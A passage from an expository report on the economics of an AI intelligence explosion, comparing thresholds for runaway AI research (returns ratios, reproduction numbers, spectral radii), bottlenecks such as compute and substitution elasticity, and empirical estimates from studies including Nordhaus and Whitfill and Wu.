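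Data from steady growth can identify the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. If chip research involved enough duplicated effort that λ was 0.5, the same data would imply that β was 0.1, and the ratio r would still be 5. The position of the critical threshold depends only on this ratio, so the separate values are not needed to locate it.

### When technology supplies the researchers

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run, and let C be the computing power available. The number of researchers is then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

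dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution in their models of faster computers. If C is constant, the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p exceeds 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1.

When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who find ideas 2^λ times as fast. But improvements are now 2^β times as hard to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. It is faster if λ is greater than β and slower if λ is smaller.

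In the next table λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The entries are the months from the start.

| Doublings completed | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.83) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 24 | 25.8 | 36 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 36 | 41.6 | 84 |
| 5 | 33.7 | 60 | 80.7 | 372 |
| 10 | 39.7 | 120 | 242 | 12,276 |

At β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so any number of doublings fits into about 41 months. This is a finite-time singularity, and it requires a feedback loop that can run arbitrarily fast. At β = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the tenth ends after more than a thousand years.

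Below the threshold, progress slows down but doesn't stop. At β = 1.2, efficiency takes about twenty years to rise a thousandfold, compared with ten at the critical value. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give an example in which r is 0.7 and AI researchers are so numerous that the first doubling takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. They call this a "fizzle", but very roughly estimate that it is comparable to a year's improvement in leading AI systems at the time of writing. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

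For a given r, duplication does not move the threshold, but it makes doubling times change more slowly on either side of it. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. When r is 3, this factor is 0.63 if λ is 1 and 0.79 if λ is 0.5. When r is 0.7, the factors are 1.35 and 1.16.

It seems unlikely that r would be exactly 1 by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold it there. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed lockdowns when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell, which in many countries kept the average number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods. Governments might likewise restrict AI research when progress seems too fast and relax the restrictions when it seems too slow.

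### What counts as a doubling

The loop gain in Chalmers's argument depended on the scale used to measure intelligence. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by defining a doubling of software by its effect on research. An improvement in ability counts as one doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the old system would. The new system doesn't have to be twice as intelligent to meet this definition.

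Ord's version is narrower because A represents only efficiency. He says it therefore describes an efficiency or labour explosion, and that an intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make systems more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. The bound holds only if these researchers can already do every part of the research, as the model assumes.

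A constant r is also an assumption. Eth and Davidson defend it partly with a theoretical argument that if a field offers many independent problems, some thousands of times harder than others, researchers who solve the easy ones first need roughly a constant multiple of past effort for each further step. They also cite experience curves in industries such as shipbuilding and aerospace, where each doubling of cumulative production lowers unit cost by about the same percentage. This pattern has held for decades in transistors and solar panels. But experience curves mostly measure learning by production workers. Eth and Davidson admit that a mistake about the relationship between effort and progress could overturn their whole analysis.

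### One condition under several names

Several authors have published what look like different thresholds for runaway progress in AI. Under the assumptions above, they are the same threshold.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Jones's equation gives the same number, λ/β, if research effort grows exponentially, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, and technology grows λ/β times as fast. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts this in terms of growth rates, with outputs growing by r times g percent when inputs grow by g percent.

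Ord also uses the letter r, but for the growth exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and Eth and Davidson's both have a critical value of 1 but usually differ elsewhere. For chips (λ = 1 and β = 0.2), the returns ratio is 5 and the growth exponent is 1.8. Solomonoff's model had an exponent of 2 because it assumed that computing never gets harder to improve. The measured difficulty of chip research would have lowered his exponent only slightly, if the researchers had really run on chips.

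The third version comes from epidemiology and from the mathematics of stability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research,

R = χa/σ.

The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which research could speed up when AI ability rises by 1 percent. Only a fraction of this gain, χ, reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. Burtsev calls this fraction operational closure. The hardening rate, σ, is the percentage by which further improvement slows when ability rises by 1 percent, because some of the easier ideas have been used up.

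Suppose a 1 percent improvement in ability could speed up research by 0.8 percent, but half of this gain is lost because engineers must check the AI's code and throw much of it away. Research then speeds up by only 0.4 percent. If the same improvement makes the next one 0.3 percent harder to find, R is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. If the engineers had to discard more code and only 30 percent of the original 0.8 percent gain remained, R would be 0.8.

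Burtsev measures ability by how cheaply a system completes a fixed set of research tasks. He uses the logarithm of the cost, so that every halving counts equally. To compare his condition with Jones's, write x for log A. The equation with L = CA becomes

dx/dt = δC^λ · e^(λx) · e^(−βx).

For each 1 percent improvement in A, the second factor, feedback, rises by λ percent, and the third, growing difficulty, lowers the rate by β percent. So χa is λ, σ is β, and R is λ/β.

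| Source | Condition for acceleration | In Jones's symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | r above 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| Ord | growth exponent above 1 | 1 + λ − β > 1 |
| Burtsev | R above 1 | λ/β > 1 |

Burtsev adds that economists led by Tom Cunningham independently derived a closely related condition in 2026. The agreement makes an algebraic error less likely, but it is weak evidence about the real world because all the models assume that feedback and difficulty affect research in roughly the same way.

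### Why neutrons and technology behave differently

In Fermi's pile, a loop gain above 1 produced only exponential growth, while a returns ratio above 1 in these models produces faster-than-exponential growth. This difference needs an explanation because both numbers measure how well something reproduces itself.

A neutron disappears when an atom absorbs it, so a pile needs a k of at least 1 to keep its neutrons from dying out. Above that value, neutrons multiply in proportion to their number. Jones observes that cells do too, and that bacteria that doubled every 20 minutes without limit would weigh as much as the Earth within two days. He thinks there is no comparable physical reason for ideas to multiply in proportion to their number.

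Inventions, however, stay in use. A fixed staff keeps adding to technology even without feedback, so feedback isn't needed to prevent decline. For feedback to reach the critical value, a *percentage* gain has to reproduce itself. Suppose two identical laboratories are run entirely by AI researchers, and one finds an improvement that puts it 1 percent ahead. With λ at 1, by the time the other laboratory has doubled its technology, the lead has shrunk to 0.5 percent if r is 0.5, stayed at 1 percent if r is 1, and grown to 1.4 percent if r is 2.

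If each percentage gain in technology leads to another of the same size, technology grows at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth. If each gain leads to a larger one, the percentage rate rises and growth is super-exponential. This is why the loop gain and the growth exponent cross 1 together here, although they generally have separate thresholds. The loop gain here applies to percentage changes in technology, or equivalently to changes in its logarithm, whereas in the pile it applied to the number of neutrons.

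When r is below 1, one doubling of computing power eventually leads to 1/(1 − r) doublings of research labour, which parallels the formula 1/(1 − k) for feedback that dies out. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2, so that r is 0.5 and software efficiency grows each year by a constant amount proportional to computing power. If a laboratory doubles its computing power, its software eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Research labour is computing power times efficiency, so it ends up four times as large, which is two doublings. At an r of 0.9 there would be ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in research labour, but this would take a very long time.

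### Speed is a separate matter

Burtsev concludes that the threshold for an explosion is not tied to a level of ability, since nothing in his reproduction number, χa/σ, refers to one. This conflicts with the usual way of forecasting an explosion. The threshold could lie below human-level AI if engineers pass improvements on efficiently and easy ideas are plentiful, or above it if they are not. A capability threshold might still matter, for instance because χ jumps once machines no longer need people to check their work, but anyone who claims this has to show that crossing it would raise the reproduction number past 1.

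More spending does not move the threshold either, at least in the basic model, because it speeds up the feedback and the using up of easy ideas by the same factor. In Jones's equation, more computing power multiplies the whole right-hand side and does not change the exponent. With λ at 1, ten times the computing power would shorten the first doubling in the earlier table from 12 months to 1.2. At β = 2, the next doubling would take 2.4 months and the one after that 4.8, so progress would be ten times faster but still slowing down. Burtsev allows that computing power can also raise χ or a, for example by letting researchers test more of the AI's proposals, and then it does change the reproduction number.

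How fast AI ability rises is therefore poor evidence of whether R is above or below 1. When R is just above 1, a small lead barely grows. It grows by only about 0.8 percent a year if R is 1.1, improvements take half a year to reach the next system, and the starting speed and difficulty are those in Burtsev's scenarios. When research is extremely fast, the delay limits a lead to multiplying by at most R in each cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much anyone spends.

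### A threshold that can be crossed twice

The reproduction number, R, can rise above 1 and later fall below it. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and he sets present ability at 0 and the limit at 1. Improvements get harder as ability nears the limit, so σ grows without bound and R falls towards zero. Operational closure, χ, starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves. The feedback loop therefore strengthens at first, then weakens as the growing difficulty outweighs the gain in closure.

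He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 on this scale and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys in which the median expert expected it around 2050. He then varies only the recursive gain, a. The table's second column follows from his formula, and the rest are his results.

| Recursive gain a | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval in years |
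|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R never comes near 1, but feedback still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. In the third, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 when ability is about 0.11, and falls back below 1 at about 0.30. The supercritical period therefore ends well short of AGI, the event that is supposed to start it. In the last row, R is above 1 from the beginning, and the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than six months.

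In this model, the strength of the feedback matters a great deal, but there is no sharp change at the critical value. The equations therefore do not support attributing the fall from 74 years to 25 to crossing the threshold. With a gain of 2.8, R peaks at 0.99 and never crosses the threshold, yet superintelligence arrives only about two years later than with a gain of 3.

Burtsev calls the scenarios illustrations. He says that no direct measurements yet determine the recursive gain, the growth in operational closure or the rate of hardening, and he also chose the positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale. The scenarios also assume a fixed limit, but a new kind of AI architecture could move it outwards and immediately raise R. There might then be several supercritical periods, with slower progress in between.

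Physical infrastructure adds a different kind of limit. In one example, superintelligence requires 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and supply grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If supply is eight times what AGI requires when AGI arrives, it doesn't delay the third scenario in the table. If supply is only twice what AGI requires, the interval between AGI and superintelligence lengthens from 11.8 years to about 15.6. The reproduction number at each level of ability is the same in both cases, because the shortage limits which systems anyone can run but doesn't change the research loop.

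### Laboratories that are critical only together

Turing's comparison of minds with piles left out conversation, which can make a supercritical group out of people who are each subcritical. Burtsev shows that laboratories can combine in the same way. Suppose a 1 percent improvement at laboratory X leads to a further 0.7 percent at X and, through published papers and engineers who change jobs, 0.4 percent at its rival Y. An improvement at Y likewise leads to 0.7 percent at Y and 0.4 percent at X. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is only 0.7, so its feedback would fade without the other. Across the two laboratories, however, each 1 percent improvement leads to a further 1.1 percent, so the pair is supercritical.

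When there are more laboratories and their exchanges are unequal, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix. The matrix's spectral radius then replaces k. It is the factor by which a gain circulating among the laboratories eventually multiplies each round.

He compares three such networks. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader has a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the second, laboratories each have a reproduction number below 1 but share a lot, with 20 percent less research effort. In the third, rival blocs of countries put in 20 percent more effort than the closed laboratories but learn from one another slowly. The blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for the open network and 10.4 for the closed one. But the open network goes from AGI to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, compared with 4.4 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories.

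The ranking depends on how much exchange Burtsev assumed, so it doesn't show whether openness is dangerous in practice. The mathematical point is more secure, and it affects what one would have to measure. Every company in an industry could correctly report that its own feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, while the industry as a whole was past the threshold.

### Are the returns to thinking high?

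Yudkowsky set out the opposing arguments about these parameters long before anyone tried to estimate them for AI. The argument for a fizzle is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would then gain only log(w). Using base-10 logarithms, it would gain 6 units from a million units of work. Adding those 6 units to the million would raise the gain to about 6.000003, and further rounds would add practically nothing.

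The conclusion of this argument depends on the units, as with Chalmers's intelligence scale. The argument assumes that a unit of improvement is worth one unit of work. If the six units were instead six doublings of the AI's speed, the AI would do 64 times as much work in the next round, and the gains would continue.

Yudkowsky's case for high returns begins with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better brains had become drastically harder to find and selection pressure had stayed constant, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, and one difficulty is that selection pressure may not have been constant. Once hominids had tools and language, intelligence may have become more useful, so selection for it could have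 grown stronger. The record would then fit a large β as well as a small one.

His second argument is stronger. Farming, science and computers all led to further discoveries, but none let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic methods. An AI could use its discoveries to improve itself in all of these ways. Jones's work on education shows how tight the human limit is. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years make them about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation has to start again. Better education can raise the quality of researchers once, but it can't make that quality grow exponentially, as their numbers can.

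Thorstad's answer, that cleverer researchers also face harder problems, fits the fall in research productivity. But that fall shows only that β is positive, and a fizzle requires β to exceed λ. The historical figures also come from research by people, whose number and abilities did not rise in proportion to the technology they were improving. These figures measure the difficulty that self-improving machines would face, but largely without the feedback that might overcome it. Machines that could do all AI research would be well above the threshold if that research resembles research on chips, but far below it if it resembles plant breeding.

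## Bottlenecks and combined feedback loops

The comparison with chips and plant breeding assumes that machines can do all the research. If AI systems do only 90 percent of it and people do the rest at their old pace, research can run at most ten times as fast as before.

A limit like this can stop an explosion even when returns to research are good. In the earlier case, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so the returns ratio r is 2. If software efficiency, A, starts at 1 and the automated 90 percent of the work speeds up in proportion to A, a project that used to take a year takes 0.1 + 0.9/A years. Improvements also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by the square root of A.

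| Efficiency A | Speed of research | Growth rate (start = 1) | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 81 | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

At the start, a 1 percent gain in efficiency speeds up research by 0.9 percent and makes the next gain 0.5 percent harder to find, so the loop gain is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. As efficiency rises, the human part takes up a growing share of research time, so further gains speed up research less. The loop gain falls to 1 when efficiency has risen ninefold. Growth slows from then on, and is back to its original rate when efficiency has risen 81-fold.

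### How easily one input replaces another

The tenfold limit assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest, but often it partly can. For example, a laboratory that is short of computing power for experiments can have its researchers think harder about which ones to run.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 5 percent more machines per worker, ε is 0.5. If they use about 20 percent more, ε is 2. Economists call the inputs complements when ε is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

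Suppose research needs thinking, L, and computing power for experiments, K, in a formula that gives them equal weight:

research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

When ε is 1, research equals the square root of the product of K and L. In the next table, K stays at 1 while AI systems multiply the amount of thinking.

| Thinking | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
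| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| unlimited | 2 | 512 | unlimited | unlimited |

The scarce input caps research output only when the elasticity of substitution between research inputs is below 1. At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory with no computing power could still do a quarter of its original research.

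The columns for 0.9 and 1 have similar values over a long range, although only the 0.9 column has a ceiling. An elasticity slightly below 1 rules out a finite-time singularity whenever ideas get harder to find, but it still allows research to speed up several hundredfold. The size of the ceiling therefore matters in practice at least as much as whether ε is above or below 1.

### Automation one task at a time

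In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones divide production into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is below 1, so the scarcest task limits output. The idea comes from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, and people spend more of their income on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

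In research, a single burst of automation produces a one-time gain. Suppose machines take over a share a of the tasks and become unlimited in number. People move to the remaining tasks, and research rises by a factor of at most

1/(1 − a)^(1/(1 − ε)).

If a is 0.9 and ε is 0, this limit is tenfold, as in the opening example. If ε is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. In both cases, growth eventually returns to its old rate as long as ideas get harder to find.

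Continual automation has a more lasting effect. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With ε at 0.5, they accomplish about 11 percent more each year, just as if their number were growing. Aghion and his co-authors show that this can sustain steady exponential growth with a fixed number of researchers. Growth doesn't explode, because this version of their model takes the pace of automation as given rather than letting it rise with technology.

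The results depend heavily on the elasticity ε. If ε is exactly 1, a single burst of automation permanently raises the growth rate. If it is above 1, machines can produce output without people, and under fairly general conditions ordinary investment in machines is enough to make growth explode, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason for treating values below 1 as the natural case.

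They then consider complete automation. If machines do all the work of producing goods, and technology keeps improving at a fixed rate, the growth rate of output rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. If machines do all the research instead, output becomes infinite at a definite date, provided β is below 1. Better ideas raise output, some of that output goes into building more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If ε is below 1, this loop breaks when even a small share of essential research can be done only by people. A fixed number of people can do only so much of that work, which limits total research however many machines do the rest. If ε equals 1, however, the three economists find that a singularity is possible without complete automation.

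Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that it is also possible with ε below 1 if technology itself drives the automation. Complete automation never arrives in this model, but the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking as AI improves. With computing power and the number of researchers fixed, two ratios must both exceed 1:

λη/β and λμ/((1 − ε)β).

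When technology improves by 1 percent, the output of a unit of computing power on automated tasks rises by η percent, and the human-only share shrinks by μ percent.

If λ and η are 1 and β and ε are 0.5, the efficiency ratio is 2, which is above the threshold. For the capability ratio to exceed the threshold too, each doubling of technology has to remove at least 16 percent of the tasks that people still do. If it removes a quarter of them, the ratio is 1.66 and progress accelerates without limit. If it removes only a tenth, the ratio is 0.61 and progress eventually slows, even though the efficiency ratio is still 2.

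A high value of one ratio cannot make up for a low value of the other. More efficient systems provide more automated labour, but only for tasks that AI can already do. More capable systems can do more of the tasks, but without gains in efficiency, the same computing power has to be divided among them. Tadepalli estimates from recent data on AI progress that the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45, and finds an explosion in 49 percent of simulations. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that too little automated labour is a more likely obstacle than tasks that only people can do.

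### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines a singularity as a boundary beyond which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Nordhaus regards substitutability, or how easily information technology can replace everything else in production, as the key question. If replacement is easy, signs of it should eventually appear in national statistics, so he looked for them there.

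The main simulation in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, assumes that the amount of labour is constant, that technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. A 10 percent improvement in capital raises output by about 3 percent when capital earns 30 percent of all income, and by about 9 percent when it earns 90 percent. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful, so growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

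Nordhaus derived six predictions from this kind of model and compared them with economic data.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent | It was rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods would become very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly |
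| The capital stock would grow relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information technology would make up more and more of the capital stock | It did, but slowly |
| Wage growth would speed up | It was slowing |

The evidence went against four of the six predictions, by the blog post's count. Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017 and published the final version in 2021. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post covering both the original and the published paper, summarises the conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

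The tests are good evidence that machines had not become an easy substitute for labour across the economy, but much weaker evidence about a feedback loop inside AI research. Nordhaus's simulation accelerates without any feedback from output to innovation, so its predictions can fail even if such a loop exists. The loop could also pass its threshold inside a few companies long before national figures for wages or capital moved. Extrapolating a slow trend to 2100 assumes that the trend won't accelerate, which is the point in dispute.

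Weak links can limit how much enormous progress in one input raises productivity. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each person about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He thinks it quite possible that growth will accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow an acceleration caused by AI.

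### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research has its own bottleneck if progress depends on large experiments. AI systems could supply any amount of thinking, but the available computing power would still limit how quickly their ideas could be tested. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking and computing power can substitute for each other.

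Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion once AI can do all the researchers' work depends on ε. If ε is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, and the familiar condition applies that λ must exceed β. If ε is exactly 1, only part of the research effort grows, so the requirement is stricter. When thinking and computing power have equal weight, for instance, λ must be more than twice β. If ε is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research, and an explosion can occur only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider that fairly implausible, because research by people alone could then set off an explosion.

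They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year. There are 27 observations, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25. Following the definition of ε, they compared computing power per employee with wages relative to the price of computing power. If relative wages doubled and a company used six times as much computing power per employee, ε would be about 2.6.

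That is close to the first estimate, 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes. The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. An experiment may have to be nearly as large as the largest models to show what will work in them, so it needs more computing power as those models grow. The second estimate of ε is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

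The two estimates can differ this much because they use different measures of quantity and price for the same purchases. Suppose a company keeps the same staff while the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level relative to wages. The company buys 100 times as much computing power for research, and its largest training run also uses 100 times as much. In the first version, a tenfold change in relative price led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of inputs, so ε is 2. In the second, each large experiment costs ten times as much as before relative to wages, and the company runs the same number of them, so the ratio of experiments to staff is unchanged and ε is 0.

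Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correctly specified. The second has a serious weakness in its data, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no variation from which to estimate its effect. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

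The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. In one robustness check, they calculated computing prices differently and it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, although by only about one standard error. With the equal weights used earlier, an elasticity of 0.89 would let research speed up roughly 300-fold before reaching its ceiling, while an elasticity near zero would allow almost no acceleration.

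The most useful question to settle is whether small experiments can predict the behaviour of large models. If AI systems get better at extrapolating from small tests, the same computing power will yield more useful results each year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

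Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This also suits much of AI research, where a system can quickly test whether a change to its own code makes it faster. But in biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

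### Adding up several loops

So far this report has treated the supply of computing power as fixed. But AI systems can also help to design chips and run chip factories, and the income they bring in can pay for more chips and factories. These additional loops can lift a process above the threshold when its software loop is too weak to do so alone.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects by multiplying the strengths of the links along each loop and then adding up the loops. Suppose a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of algorithms makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by 0.7 percent. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with a strength of 1 − β, or 0.5 if β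 is 0.5. The total is 1.06, just above the critical value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues treat a bottleneck as something that weakens a link. If a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers the second link from 0.7 to 0.5, for example, the total falls to 0.9. Their own rough calibration puts present feedback below the threshold.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns. The threshold therefore depends on the whole network, as it did for Burtsev's laboratories.

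Suppose AI systems do all the research in two sectors, software and chips. The amount of research they can do is the software's efficiency multiplied by the chips' performance, so doubling either one doubles it. Suppose also that each doubling of research leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance.

| | Further doublings of software | Further doublings of chips | Total |
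|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling of software | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| One doubling of chips | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The loop gain is 0.7 if only software can improve and 0.6 if only chips can, so in either case each round of improvements is smaller than the last. When both can improve, one doubling leads to 1.3 further doublings, then to 1.69, and so on. The four numbers in the middle columns form a matrix whose spectral radius, 1.3, is the loop gain of the whole system.

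The total is this simple only because both technologies affect research in the same way. Suppose instead that better software helps only chip research and better chips help only software research. If a doubling of software leads to 0.6 doublings of chips, and a doubling of chips leads to 2 doublings of software, then a gain in software improves chips enough to produce a further software gain 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times as large. The combined loop is above the threshold even though neither technology directly helps its own research.

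In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the equations reach a singularity within six years. That seems to require strong returns in software. In the two-sector example, automating only 5 percent of chip research would cut its contribution from 0.6 to roughly 0.03, bringing the total to 0.73, well below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's condition on capability. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

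### The loop through the whole economy

The economic loop is weak today because people do most of the work and their number doesn't rise with output. As a rough calculation, suppose machines account for a third of the inputs to production. If the economy and its stock of machines both double, the extra machines provide about a third of the next doubling. If research effort doubles too, it provides about another third, based on the returns measured for the American economy (r of about 0.33). The total is 0.67 of a doubling, so growth cannot sustain its own acceleration.

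Suppose machines can do all human work, and only land and other natural resources, with a weight of a tenth, remain fixed. The total becomes 0.9 + 0.33, or 1.23. Ideas are still as hard to find, but the economy passes the threshold because it can now build its own workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, similarly finds that standard growth models generally produce explosive growth once the economy can enlarge its workforce by reinvesting output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also expect that fully automating production alone would have a dramatic effect, since machines could then replicate themselves.

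The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that natural resources keep a fixed share of one tenth, which requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them and all other inputs. If resources are harder to replace than that, their share grows as machines become plentiful, and the total feedback can fall back below 1.

### Fast loops and slow ones

The loops run at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use better software for research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

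| Loop | How a gain returns | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Better AI systems find better algorithms and training methods | Almost immediate for some changes, but a long training run can take three months or more |
| Chip design | AI systems design chips that run more AI systems | Factories have to make and install the new chips |
| Chip production | AI systems improve factories and the machines in them | Years to build a factory, and decades to replace the most advanced chip-printing machines |
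| Wider economy | Higher output pays for more research and computing power | Investors have to finance and build the power stations, factories and machines |

A slow loop can determine whether growth accelerates, while a fast one determines how strongly. In the two-sector example, suppose software adjusts quickly and chips take years. One doubling of chip performance sets off a series of software improvements. The software loop has a gain of 0.7, so these improvements fade, but by then research labour has doubled 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times. Each doubling of research labour produces 0.6 doublings of chip performance, so the next generation of chips improves by two doublings. The software loop, though too weak to cause runaway growth by itself, has raised the gain of the chip loop from 0.6 to 2.

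In this case, the pace of chip manufacturing limits how quickly progress accelerates. If each turn of the loop takes three years, five turns take fifteen, with a burst of software progress after each new generation of chips. If software alone has a gain above 1, the acceleration can instead begin within months and continue until computing power, data or some other bottleneck brings the gain back below 1.

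## Whether AI research has passed the threshold

Some researchers estimate the software loop's returns ratio r, which would be the loop gain if AI systems did all the research and computing power did not limit progress. Others estimate the gain today, while people still do much of the work. Most estimates of r for AI software are above 1, while a calculation from September 2026 implies that today's gain is about 0.56. Both can be right, because a 1 percent improvement in AI software does not yet produce 1 percent more research.

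### Chess engines and other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computing power it needed to play equally well, using 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day.

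The quickest way to estimate r for Stockfish is to divide the growth rate of its efficiency, 55 percent a year, by the growth rate of its testing, 23 percent a year, which gives 2.4. This shortcut works only if both have settled into steady growth. If the developers had never increased their testing, the program would still have improved, but the growth rate of testing would have been zero and the estimate of r infinite.

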